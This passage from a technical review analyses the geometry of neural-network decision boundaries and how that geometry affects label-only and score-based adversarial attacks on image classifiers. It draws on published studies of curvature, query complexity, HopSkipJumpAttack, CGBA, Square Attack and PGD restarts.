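Starting from TEA gives distances 22% to 30% smaller after 1,000 queries. After 20,000, the distances are about 4% smaller on two networks and slightly larger on the other two. The better start saves queries but does not clearly improve the final result. Swaminathan and Akgün note that CGBA-H does not explore again once it is trapped in a narrow region.

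The CGBA-H figures are close to those of Reza and colleagues, who reached 4.03 on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries. The two groups got very different results for HopSkipJumpAttack, which ended at 7.99 in one set of experiments and at 79.6, barely below its starting distance, in the other. TEA's advantage over that attack is therefore not reliable.

Tajima and Ono's experiments show the same pattern for untargeted attacks. They started from an image that combined the coarse structure of the original with the fine detail of a fractal, instead of from random noise. With one of their two fractals, average distortion on the four networks was 23% to 44% lower after 2,000 queries, but between 1% lower and 4% higher after 30,000. *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (2026) also presents a way to improve the start, meant to find a first direction with a shorter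 distance to the boundary and a smaller angle to the ideal direction.

The better start's lead fades, so it and the ordinary start probably lead to dips of similar depth in most cases. If a typical search ended in a poor dip that a better start could avoid, the lead should have lasted. Medians could still hide a benefit for the minority of pairs that get badly stuck, which is why Vo and colleagues also report averages and hard-case counts. An evaluator can test whether a new start frees those pairs by counting how many remain above a fixed distortion with and without it, once both searches have levelled off.

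## How rough are decision boundaries in fact?

Researchers often blame the shape of the boundary when a search gets stuck. Xiao and colleagues write in the appendix to their BOSH paper that a neural network's decision boundary "can be very unsmooth" and contains many local optima. The accompanying figure only illustrates what a boundary might look like, so it isn't evidence. As explained earlier, their measured slices contain two dips by construction, and the spread of their 400 runs could have several causes.

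"Rough" can mean that the boundary curves strongly, that it has kinks where it changes direction abruptly, or that the boundary distance has many separate dips. Only separate dips trap a search in a local optimum, and they can occur without strong curvature or kinks.

### Curvature, kinks and dips

The curvature of a curve at a point is $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the circle that fits it best there. A boundary in $d$-dimensional space has $d-1$ principal curvatures at each point, one for each of $d-1$ perpendicular directions along the surface. Here, curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the original input and negative where the region with the wrong label bulges toward the input.

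Suppose the boundary meets a ray at a right angle, at distance $r$ from the input, and has curvature $\kappa$ in some direction. Moving a short way $t$ along the boundary in that direction changes the squared distance to about

$$r^2+(1-\kappa r)\,t^2 .$$

The point is a local minimum of the distance if $\kappa$ is below $1/r$ in every direction. A flat boundary meets this condition, as does one that bulges toward the input. If $\kappa$ is above $1/r$ in some direction, the boundary curves around the input more tightly than a sphere of radius $r$, and the distance falls as the search moves in that direction. When $r = 0.1$, this requires a curvature above 10.

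If the boundary distance varies smoothly over all directions, any two dips have a pass between them where some curvature is at least $1/r$. In that case, there can't be a second dip if curvature stays below this limit everywhere. But the boundary distance can also have kinks and jumps, and then there can be several dips without strong curvature.

A boundary can have several dips without curving, as a linear classifier with three labels shows. Suppose the input is at the origin and the original label wins wherever $x_1<1$ and $x_2<1.2$. The boundary then consists of two straight lines, with dips at distances 1 and 1.2 and a corner at distance 1.56. A search that ends in the second dip reports a distance 20% too large. Separate dips don't require a corner either. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, draw a boundary made of two separate spheres. An input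 between them has a nearest point on each, however gently the spheres curve. Conversely, a single round region of wrong label with a radius of 0.1 has a strongly curved boundary but gives only one dip.

Networks of ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their decision boundaries are made of flat pieces joined at creases. The creases can create many dips that hardly matter. For example, a regular 36-sided polygon centred on the input has a dip on every side, but its corners are only 0.4% farther away than the middles of its sides. The number of dips matters less for measuring robustness than how much they differ in depth.

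Kinks also make curvature hard to measure. The usual formula needs second derivatives, which are zero on each flat piece and don't exist at a kink, so it gives no curvature anywhere, even on a boundary that looks round from a distance. Some researchers instead compare slopes at nearby points, and others replace ReLUs with smooth units. Both methods treat a series of kinks as a smooth bend, so neither measures the kinks themselves.

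### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues tested flatness indirectly. They restricted the attacker to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions and measured how much farther away the boundary became. On a flat boundary, a random subspace contains on average a share $m/d$ of the squared length of the boundary's normal vector, so the smallest change within the subspace should be about

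$$\sqrt{\frac dm}$$

times the smallest change overall. With a hundredth of the dimensions, the factor is 10.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, using 1,000 images each and subspaces with a hundredth to a quarter of the input dimensions. The measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. On MNIST, a hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight, so the results vary with the choice of subspace. With so few dimensions, a perfectly flat boundary would give an average of about 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.32, and they measured 1.05 and 0.34. On average, these boundaries behave much like flat ones at up to ten times the smallest distance.

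This does not prove that the boundaries are flat, because the theorem behind the experiment shows only that a boundary with low enough curvature must follow the prediction. Other boundaries can follow it too. The theorem's condition is also strict. For subspaces with a hundredth of the dimensions, the radius of curvature must be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary, everywhere on the boundary between two classes. Because the full curvature is hard to compute in so many dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted two-dimensional slices, each containing the direction to the nearest boundary point and a random direction. The boundary was almost straight except where the boundaries of two wrong classes met, as at the corner in the linear example.

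However, random directions can easily miss strong curvature. On average, the curvature along a random direction equals the mean of all the principal curvatures. If 30 of the 3,071 principal curvatures on a CIFAR-10 boundary were 10 and the rest were zero, a typical random slice would have a curvature of about 0.1.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, summarise later studies by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which suggest that the boundary is nearly flat in most directions but significantly curved in a few. The curved directions are largely the same for different images, and small adversarial changes tend to lie along them.

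Jetley and colleagues then moved images along the most strongly curved of these shared directions. Adding a faint diamond-striped pattern made a CIFAR-10 network classify a deer as a frog, and the same pattern worked on other images. As they moved an image along such a direction, the score for the class often rose or fell steadily on either side of a single turning point, whereas a jagged score would have gone up and down many times. But they chose directions with a consistent effect across many images, so this is weak evidence about the directions in which a search for one image might get stuck.

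Theory shows that deep networks can have far more curved boundaries. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied smooth, untrained networks with random weights, as a baseline for comparison with trained ones. If the weights are large enough, each layer pushes nearby inputs farther apart on average. The boundary is flat in the last layer, and tracing it back to the input bends it a little more at every layer. Some of its principal curvatures grow exponentially with the number of layers. Training may produce a much flatter boundary.

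### Fifty directions around one image

The most detailed measurements on trained networks come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data. Most of the results are for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly.

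For each image, they first looked for the smallest change that altered the label. They then looked for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on. Each change $\delta_m$ solves

$$\min_{\delta_m}\ \frac{1}{L(x+\delta_m)}+c\,\|\delta_m\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_m\perp\delta_1,\dots,\delta_{m-1},$$

where $L$ is the network's error on the correct label and $c$ sets the weight given to the length of the change. The label must also change, and every pixel must stay within its legal range. The optimiser uses gradients, so each length is an upper bound, as with any attack. They stopped after 50 directions, which they found for every CIFAR-10 image.

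On a single flat boundary, this procedure would find one direction and then fail, because every direction at right angles to the first runs parallel to the boundary. The boundary near these images must therefore bend around them or consist of several faces, unless the optimiser badly missed the nearest point. The boundary was also close to the images along many of the directions. For the ordinary network, a change of length 0.25 cut accuracy from 95% to 2% along the first direction and to 10% along the tenth. For the adversarially trained network, a change of length 1 cut accuracy from 91% to 36% along the first direction, but only to 74% along the tenth.

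#### Between the directions

The boundary could still be far away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the first $n$ directions and found the boundary along each by binary search. The distances increased smoothly with $n$, and more slowly after the first few dimensions. The boundary mostly stayed close within these subspaces.

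They take this as evidence against two older explanations, that adversarial examples are isolated points and that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary. The evidence against isolated points is good, since adversarial examples lay in dozens of perpendicular directions and often in between. It also makes thin spikes an unlikely general explanation. It is much weaker evidence against separate dips, for four reasons.

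- In 50 dimensions, two random directions are usually within about 16° of a right angle. Samples so far apart can't show how the distance changes over a turn of a few degrees, which is the scale on which a local search works.
- The results leave out directions where the boundary lay outside the legal pixel range. For the ordinary network, this could be as many as 60% of the samples, and those omitted are likely to include many where the boundary is far away.
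- Binary search can miss an earlier crossing of the boundary.
- The histograms combine samples from all 100 images, which can give a smooth overall pattern even if the distance rises and falls unevenly around each image.

Paiton and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices. In some, the distance to the boundary changed smoothly from one direction to the next. Less often, the boundary was much farther away between two directions, like a ridge between two dips. They chose the slice for each image from the subspace where the boundary receded most, so these plots favour ridges. There may also be a way around a ridge through dimensions that a slice can't show.

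#### The curvature they measured

For curvature, Paiton and colleagues used 50 of the images and ten boundary points per image. Let $F$ be the correct label's score minus the wrong label's, so that the boundary is where $F=0$. Along a unit vector $v$ in the surface, the curvature is

$$\kappa(v)=-\frac{v^{\top}\,\nabla^2F\,v}{\|\nabla F\|} .$$

The numerator measures how the slope of $F$ changes along $v$, and dividing by the length of the gradient gives the curvature of the surface.

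Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, so the boundary is somewhat saddle-shaped, bending around the image in some directions and away from it in others. Curvature was notably larger in the subspaces found by attacking the network than in random subspaces, so the parts of the boundary that matter to an attacker are more curved than a random slice would suggest. This helps explain why Fawzi and colleagues found random slices nearly straight, while later work found strongly curved directions.

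For ordinary networks, the average curvature near adversarial examples was negative, which means the region with the wrong label bulges toward the image on average. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it farther from the image. It affected both curvature and distance more than the network's design or its accuracy on test images did. The curvature results for the deeper WideResNet-70-16 were largely consistent with those for ResNet-50, although they came from only ten images. They showed no sign of the exponential growth with depth that Poole and colleagues found with random weights, but comparing two designs is a weak test of the effect of depth.

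The curvature measurements don't cover the kinks in a ReLU network's boundary, because Paiton and colleagues made them on networks with exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the sharp corner of a ReLU with a smooth bend. They leave ReLU networks to future work. Switching from ReLUs to ELUs had little effect on accuracy, so the large-scale shape of the boundary may well be similar for both. It is unclear whether the networks used to measure distances also had ELUs.

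They also argue that earlier formulas for curvature are wrong. They test the formulas on a sphere of radius $R$, where every principal curvature should be $1/R$. The formula used by Poole and colleagues has an average error of $1/(nR)$ in $n$ dimensions. Listing one extra value of zero beside $n-1$ correct ones would produce exactly this error. The extra value belongs to the direction perpendicular to the surface and is easy to ignore, so the objection does not undermine the exponential growth that Poole and colleagues found. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis has a much larger error. As written, it is correct only if the gradient has length 1, so the mistake may be in the description rather than the measurements.

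#### Flatter, but with more labels nearby

Adversarial training flattens the boundary but may not reduce the number of dips. Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong label each of the 50 directions led to. For eight of the ten original classes, the wrong labels were more evenly mixed around images on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. On WideResNet-70-16, this was true of six classes. Each wrong label has its own piece of boundary, and the linear example shows that two flat pieces can give two dips. A more robust network could therefore have a flatter boundary with at least as many local optima.

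To count the dips, an evaluator could start an ordinary search from each of the 50 directions and see where it ends. If all 50 runs reached the same point, the directions would be parts of one wide dip. If they ended at several points, the differences in distance would show how much a single run can overstate the minimum. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's shape but didn't follow searches along it, so their results can't replace the comparisons between runs and exact minima described earlier.

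On present evidence, the boundaries of trained image networks curve gently in most directions and more strongly in the directions that attacks use. The moderate spread of 14% that Xiao and colleagues found on their MNIST network fits this, because a boundary with a few dips of similar depth would give a spread of about that size. The claim that boundaries are "very unsmooth" is much better supported for tree ensembles, whose boundaries are staircase-shaped because of how the model works.

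### Islands of wrong labels

A classifier may also have small islands of one label inside a region of another. Each island can add a dip that measuring curvature elsewhere on the boundary would not reveal.

In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) propose a measure that can detect such islands. They generate pairs of realistic inputs that lie almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, then classify $m$ points along the straight line joining each pair. The score is the number of times the label changes from one point to the next, divided by $m$. For example, five changes across 100 points give a score of 0.05.

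On a flat boundary, the label can change at most once along a line between two boundary points. But the measure counts label changes without recording how far the boundary is from the line. Because both ends of the line are on the boundary, very shallow waves would change the label as often as deep folds, although only deep folds would hinder a search much.

When a classifier has only two input features, researchers can plot its label everywhere and see the islands directly. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover did this in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) for language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. They gave each model pairs of numbers with labels such as "Foo" or "Bar", then asked it to label every point on a 50-by-50 grid, one query per point.

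The tests covered open models from the Llama and Mistral families, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, along with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. All the models produced fragmented decision regions, even when a straight line separated the two classes and the prompt contained 128 examples. Standard classifiers trained on the same kind of data produced smooth boundaries. Larger models generally had higher accuracy but not smoother boundaries. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 256 also improved accuracy without removing the fragments. Reordering the examples moved the boundary.

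Further training on the examples from a model's own prompt left its boundary ragged, but training on 1,000 artificial classification tasks made it smoother. This worked better when Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's attention layers or its input layer than when they adjusted only the output layer. Training on straight-line tasks alone also smoothed the boundaries for curved tasks and for tasks with three or four classes. Small transformers that they trained from scratch for this kind of task learned smooth boundaries too.

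Accuracy on test points is therefore a poor guide to the shape of a boundary. This result shouldn't be extended to image networks, because the tested models receive each number as text, and nothing in that format makes 61 close to 62. An image network receives pixel values as quantities. The improvement from retraining the input layer is consistent with this explanation. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have smoother boundaries.

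### Boundary entropy and the number of queries

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove that an attacker needs more queries when the boundary has high entropy. Entropy here refers to the variety of boundaries that training might have produced, not to how jagged any one of them is.

In their setting, the attacker knows the data distribution, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The only things the attacker doesn't know are the training examples and any random choices made during training. The attacker can make at most $q$ queries, each of which returns one of two labels, and must then commit to a rule that changes every possible input by at most $\epsilon$. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible rule would.

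The proof rests on counting. There are at most $2^q$ different sequences of answers to $q$ two-way queries, so the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. Let $\rho$ be the largest share of the possible classifiers that any one rule can attack successfully. Together, the rules cover at most a share $2^q\rho$. If the attacker may fail with probability at most $\eta$, this share must be at least $1-\eta$, which gives

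$$q\ \ge\ \log_2\frac{1-\eta}{\rho}.$$

If no rule works on more than one classifier in a million and the attacker may fail 1% of the time, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The bound reaches 1,000 queries only if $\rho$ is about $2^{-1000}$, so it is useful only when training can produce an enormous variety of boundaries.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, has this variety. Głuch and Urbanke consider two classes that lie on parallel line segments. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby training examples, so knowing its shape in one place is almost no help in predicting the rest. They prove that the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training examples. If the boundary is instead a straight line, two binary searches are enough for any number of training examples, because they find two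 points on the line and these determine the rest.

The nearest-neighbour boundary is also more jagged than a straight line, but it is hard to attack because of the attacker's uncertainty about it, not its jaggedness. An attacker who knew every corner would need no queries. Smooth boundaries can also have high entropy. In one example, the two classes lie on concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and a simple network learns a smooth ellipsoid as its boundary. The attacker doesn't know the ellipsoid's orientation. For a simplified version of the resulting errors, Głuch and Urbanke prove that the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to $d$. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack, and expect a number proportional to $d^2$ to be enough.

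The theorem concerns an attacker who must work out one rule for all inputs and then stop querying, so it does not limit the searches described in earlier sections. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT concentrate their queries around a single image and do not require a map of the rest of the boundary. High entropy could make a model as a whole hard to attack while leaving the nearest adversarial example to a given photograph easy to find.

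## When does following a gradient fail, and is roughness the cause?

A search that follows a gradient can fail because its estimate of the slope is wrong, because the model's outputs obscure the slope, or because an accurate slope leads to a poor local optimum. Each of these failures can occur on a perfectly smooth boundary, although researchers sometimes blame roughness for all three. Curvature and kinks directly affect the accuracy of the estimate, but the number of dimensions seems to reduce that accuracy more.

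### Estimating which way the boundary faces

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright designed *HopSkipJumpAttack* to estimate the boundary's normal vector from labels alone. Each round has three steps.

1. Run a binary search from an adversarial point toward the original input, and stop just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
2. Query $B$ random points at a small distance $\delta$ from there. These points are the probes, and $\delta$ is the probe radius.
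3. Combine the answers into an estimated normal and move along it, away from the original label's region. In round $t$, start with a step of $D/\sqrt t$, where $D$ is the distance to the original, and halve it until the new point has a wrong label.

Let $\varphi$ be $+1$ for a wrong label and $-1$ for the original one, and let $u_b$ be the unit vector toward probe $b$. The basic estimate from the boundary point $x$ is

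$$\hat n=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b .$$

On a flat boundary, the probes that return a wrong label lean toward the normal and the others lean away from it. Adding the first group and subtracting the second gives a vector that points along the normal on average. An irregular boundary can tilt this average, and Chen and colleagues bound the tilt. Let $S$ be the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, so that the boundary is where $S=0$, and let $L$ be a limit on how fast the gradient of $S$ changes from point to point. Then

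$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb E[\hat n],\nabla S(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S(x)\|^2}.$$

The ratio $K=L/\|\nabla S(x)\|$ is at least as large as the boundary's maximum curvature at $x$. The bound therefore weakens as the curvature, the probe radius or the dimension grows. Chen and colleagues set the probe radius to $D/d$, measuring $D$ before the binary search. This cancels the dimension and leaves a bound of $1-\tfrac98K^2D^2$.

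For a CIFAR-10 image with $D=1$, the probe radius is about 0.0003. If $K$ is 0.1, the cosine is at least 0.989, so the average estimate is within 9° of the true normal. If $K$ is 0.5, the estimate is only guaranteed to be within 44°, and if $K$ is above 0.94, the bound gives no guarantee. With a probe radius of 0.01, it would give no guarantee even at $K=0.1$.

The actual tilt can be far smaller than the bound allows. If the wrong label fills a ball, a probe's chance of landing inside depends only on its angle to the normal, so by symmetry the average estimate points exactly along the normal, however small the ball is. The average estimate tilts only if the boundary has a kink or bends differently on opposite sides of the point. Where two flat faces meet at a right angle, for example, the average estimate on the crease points halfway between their normals, 45° from each. A crease farther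 away than the probe radius has no effect.

Shrinking the probe radius can make the gradient estimate worse, because binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. A random probe of radius $\delta$ in $d$ dimensions moves only about $\delta/\sqrt d$ toward or away from the boundary. If the remaining gap is much larger than that, almost every probe returns the same label. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network, radii ten or a hundred times larger or smaller than the recommended one gave less accurate estimates on average.

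HopSkipJumpAttack reduces the harm from uneven answers by subtracting the average answer $\bar\varphi$ from each $\varphi$ before adding up the vectors. Suppose only one of 100 probes returns a wrong label. Without the subtraction, the sum is mostly noise from the other 99 and typically lies about 84° from that probe's direction. With it, the probe has a weight of 1.98 and each of the others −0.02, so the estimate lies about 6° from the probe's direction. But if all 100 labels agree, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing. This would happen about nine times in ten at the tree-model corners described earlier, where ten features must all pass their thresholds.

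Kinks therefore make normals harder to estimate, but a gradient-free search isn't automatically better when the model has no gradients. Chen and colleagues attacked a random forest that first converted each MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median distortion of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the gradient-free Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. Both figures may be far above the true minimum, since exact solutions for other tree ensembles revealed gaps of that kind.

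### Large errors on a flat boundary

The bound covers only the average of infinitely many probes. An estimate from finitely many probes also has sampling noise, even on a perfectly flat boundary. On such a boundary, each HopSkipJumpAttack probe gives the same information as one of Sign-OPT's sign tests, so Ma and colleagues' formula for Sign-OPT applies to both.

HopSkipJumpAttack starts with 100 probes per estimate and increases the number in proportion to the square root of the round number. With 100 probes, the typical angle between the estimate and the true normal is 82° for a CIFAR-10 image and 89° for an ImageNet photograph. Reducing the angle to 60° would take about 1,200 probes per estimate on CIFAR-10 and 59,000 on ImageNet. A 9° tilt from curvature matters little compared with these errors.

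Using more probes reduces noise but not tilt, which stays the same until the attacker reduces the probe radius. Early in a search, a noisy estimate is often good enough, since any direction that points even slightly the right way brings the search closer to the boundary's nearest point. Ma and colleagues found that small batches of probes worked better at first and large ones worked better later, when the search was closer to that point.

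The attacker can also reduce noise without more probes, by using a similar model that they own, called a surrogate. In Ma and colleagues' attack, Prior-OPT, the surrogate's gradient gives a first guess, and sign tests on random directions at right angles to it give a second. The attack then measures the boundary distance along each of the two and weights them by how much it changes. With one surrogate whose guess has a cosine of $\alpha$ with the true slope, and $q$ vectors in all, the combined estimate has an expected squared cosine of

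$$\alpha^2+\frac{1-\alpha^2}{d-1}\left(\frac2\pi(q-2)+1\right).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, which means the surrogate's guess is 78° off. With $q=200$ on ImageNet, the guess raises the typical cosine from 0.03 to 0.20. Reaching 0.20 with random probes alone would take about 9,500 queries. Even a poor guess helps this much because random directions in 150,528 dimensions are far worse, whatever the shape of the boundary.

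### Turning along a semicircle

After estimating the boundary's normal, the attacker still has to decide how far to turn toward it. Some attacks search in a straight line from the original input along the estimated normal. This works if the boundary is flat and the estimate is good, but the line can miss a narrow region where the classifier is wrong.

CGBA, an attack by Reza and colleagues, instead searches along SurFree's semicircle, placed in the plane spanned by the current direction and the estimated normal. The classifier mislabels the boundary point at one end of the semicircle but not the original input at the other, so the label must change somewhere in between, however the boundary curves. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current boundary point is.

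CGBA tests turns of 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on until the classifier returns the original label, then bisects the arc between that point and the current one. The variant CGBA-H instead turns halfway toward the estimated normal and keeps halving the angle until the classifier returns a wrong label. It then leaves the semicircle and runs a binary search along the straight line to the original input.

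A worked example shows why CGBA suits a flat boundary and CGBA-H a curved one. Suppose the current distance is 10 and the estimated normal is exact, at 60° to the current direction. On a flat boundary, CGBA finds the best turn, 60°, and reduces the distance to 5.00. CGBA-H stops turning at 30° and reaches only 5.77. Now suppose the wrong label fills a disc of radius 2 in the plane containing the normal and the current direction. CGBA leaves the disc after a turn of 16° and ends at a distance of 9.61. CGBA-H turns 15° and then cuts through the disc to its near side, at 9.45. The best possible distance in the plane is 9.14.

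The experiments are consistent with this explanation. On ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries, CGBA reached a median distortion of 0.59 in untargeted attacks, slightly better than CGBA-H at 0.62. In targeted attacks, CGBA-H reached 4.03, while CGBA's median was about a third larger, at 5.38. Reza and colleagues also plotted the boundary around five images for each type of attack. The boundaries were gently curved in the untargeted plots and sharply curved around narrow regions in the targeted ones. Ten plots are a small sample, and each used only one estimated normal, but they agree with the distortion results.

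CGBA-H was also slightly ahead in untargeted attacks after 1,000 queries, with 5.78 compared to 6.03 for CGBA. Reza and colleagues suggest that the boundary appears more curved from the original when the current boundary point is far from it. Difficulty depends on curvature relative to distance, as in the bound for HopSkipJumpAttack, so the same boundary can be difficult at first and easy later.

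SurFree picks its plane at random instead of estimating a normal, so a comparison with it helps separate the effects of roughness and dimension. Reza and colleagues ran both attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, restricting each attack to smooth patterns with fewer and fewer dimensions. The table gives median distortions.

| Dimensions | CGBA, 1,000 queries | SurFree, 1,000 queries | CGBA, 10,000 queries | SurFree, 10,000 queries |
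|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | 10.49 | 8.93 | 1.19 | 1.62 |
| 37,632 | 7.02 | 8.44 | 0.96 | 1.58 |
| 9,408 | 5.29 | 9.88 | 0.88 | 1.71 |
| 2,352 | 4.72 | 9.29 | 1.05 | 1.73 |
| about 1,000 | 4.81 | 10.42 | 1.41 | 1.71 |

SurFree, the gradient-free search, did better than CGBA with the most dimensions and the fewest queries. Reducing the dimensions more than halved CGBA's early distortion but did not help SurFree. We would expect this pattern if sampling noise were the main obstacle to estimating a normal, but there is no obvious reason for it if the main obstacle were roughness. After 10,000 queries, CGBA did worse in the smallest spaces, presumably because they leave out the nearest adversarial examples.

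### When the model hides its gradient

Gradient masking can leave the boundary unchanged. If a two-label classifier scores the correct label 5 higher than the wrong one, it gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and the gradient of its error is proportional to the remaining 0.7%. Multiplying all scores by ten raises the gap to 50 and reduces the remaining probability to about $2\times10^{-22}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic then rounds the correct label's probability to exactly 1, so a gradient computed from it is zero. But the same label still has the highest score for every input, so the boundary stays the same and a label-only attack would run exactly as before.

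This is an example of a vanishing gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) groups vanishing and exploding gradients as one of three types of obfuscated gradient, meaning a gradient that a defence makes useless to an attacker. Another type is the shattered gradient, where the defence includes a step that has no derivative or that makes the computed derivative wrong. The last is the stochastic gradient, where the defence randomly changes the network or the input, so the gradient differs each time. Shattering is the most likely of the three to roughen the boundary too. For instance, rounding each pixel to a few levels removes the useful derivative and turns a slanting boundary into a staircase.

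The problem was widespread in early defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got around seven of them with techniques matched to each form of the problem.

Gradient masking did little to stop HopSkipJumpAttack, even though the attack estimates gradients. On a network with defensive distillation, it succeeded on 86% of MNIST images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. Randomness is more of an obstacle, because the label near the boundary can change from one query to the next. When Chen and colleagues attacked a classifier that takes a majority vote over random points around the input, their binary search became unstable, and they had to stop it farther from the boundary. With that change, the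 attack converged only slightly more slowly than on ordinary models.

#### Square Attack as a check

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a gradient-free search that uses the model's scores. When no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the search starts by adding vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that raise or lower each colour by $\epsilon$. In every later round, it picks a square at a random position, randomly sets each colour's change there to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and queries the model. It keeps the new square only if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and the search stops as soon as the label changes. The L2 version moves part of the allowed change from one square to another.

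The clearest case of a weakness that gradient attacks missed is an MNIST network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it against L2 changes instead. The table shows the share of images that the network still classified correctly after each attack, so a lower share means a stronger attack. PGD follows the model's gradient, and the other attacks use only its scores.

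| Attack | L2 limit 2.0 | L2 limit 2.5 | L2 limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Bandits (estimates gradients) | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA (gradient-free) | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| SignHunter (flips signs) | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a limit of 2.5, an evaluator who relied on 100 starts of PGD would report that the network withstands attacks on 36% of images, when the true figure is at most 2.4%. But not every gradient-free attack succeeded. SimBA did worse than a single PGD run, and SignHunter failed almost completely. SignHunter changes all 784 pixels by the same amount, which is only 0.089 at this limit, and the network was trained to withstand changes more than three times as large.

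Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to gradient masking. But restarts nearly halved the accuracy that remained after PGD, so the gradient must have been useful from some starting points. Restarts had a larger effect on two other defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. On MNIST, one PGD run reduced their accuracies to 62.4% and 70.6% respectively, while 10,000 restarts reduced them to 4.1% and 5.0%. A single run of Square Attack reduced them to 6.1% and 2.6%. In such cases, gradient masking and getting stuck overlap, because when the gradient is misleading in most places but informative in a few, PGD's success depends on where it starts.

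AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, includes Square Attack for this reason. The other three use gradients. Two are versions of PGD, and the third, FAB, searches for the nearest boundary. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked. Even attacks with similar success rates often succeeded on different images, so counting an image as robust only if it survives all four measures robustness more accurately.

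Square Attack is only a partial safeguard because it needs informative scores. If a service returns probabilities rounded to 0 and 1, no square changes the lead until the label flips, so the search has no guidance. A label-only attack still works in that case. RayS is one such attack, and it beat PGD on the three defended CIFAR-10 networks. Every adversarial example proves a weakness, so when a search with less information finds more of them, the gradient attack must have failed, even if it isn't clear how.

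### An accurate slope to the wrong place

The two-dimensional curve used earlier is smooth and its slope is known exactly, yet a descent from 100° ends in the poorer dip. The convergence theorem for HopSkipJumpAttack allows the same outcome. Chen and colleagues assume a smooth boundary and an attacker who knows the exact gradient, and prove that the search ends where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. This holds at the nearest boundary point, but also at the bottom of every other smooth dip. Chen and colleagues note that their targeted attack may get trapped in a bad local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

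The largest restart experiment suggests that this is often harmless for attacks with a fixed limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Each PGD step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x\mathcal L(x^t)\big),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the model's error, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the allowed range. The search climbs, so its local optima are peaks of the error.

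For each image, the final errors were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The runs had reached different peaks, since the angles between end points were close to 90° and the distances between them were about what one would expect for random points in the allowed range. Along a straight line between two peaks, the error dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The landscape therefore had many separate peaks of similar height, so it mattered little which one a run reached.

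Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients would find much better peaks than PGD does. Later attacks on their MNIST network support this for the type of change it was trained to resist. Mądry and colleagues had reported an accuracy of just over 89% under their strongest attacks. Three very different kinds of search later lowered it only slightly, to 88.13% for the best white-box attack, 88.25% for Square Attack, and 87.58% for HopSkipJumpAttack, which was tested on its own sample of images.

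But PGD failed badly on this same network under an L2 limit, so agreement between restarts under one measure of distortion is weak evidence about another. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be much higher isolated peaks that gradient methods would rarely find. The nearest adversarial examples that solvers found for small networks were of this kind, since random starts seldom led to them. Similarly, the Carlini–Wagner runs on one MNIST digit ended close together, but none matched the best label-only run.

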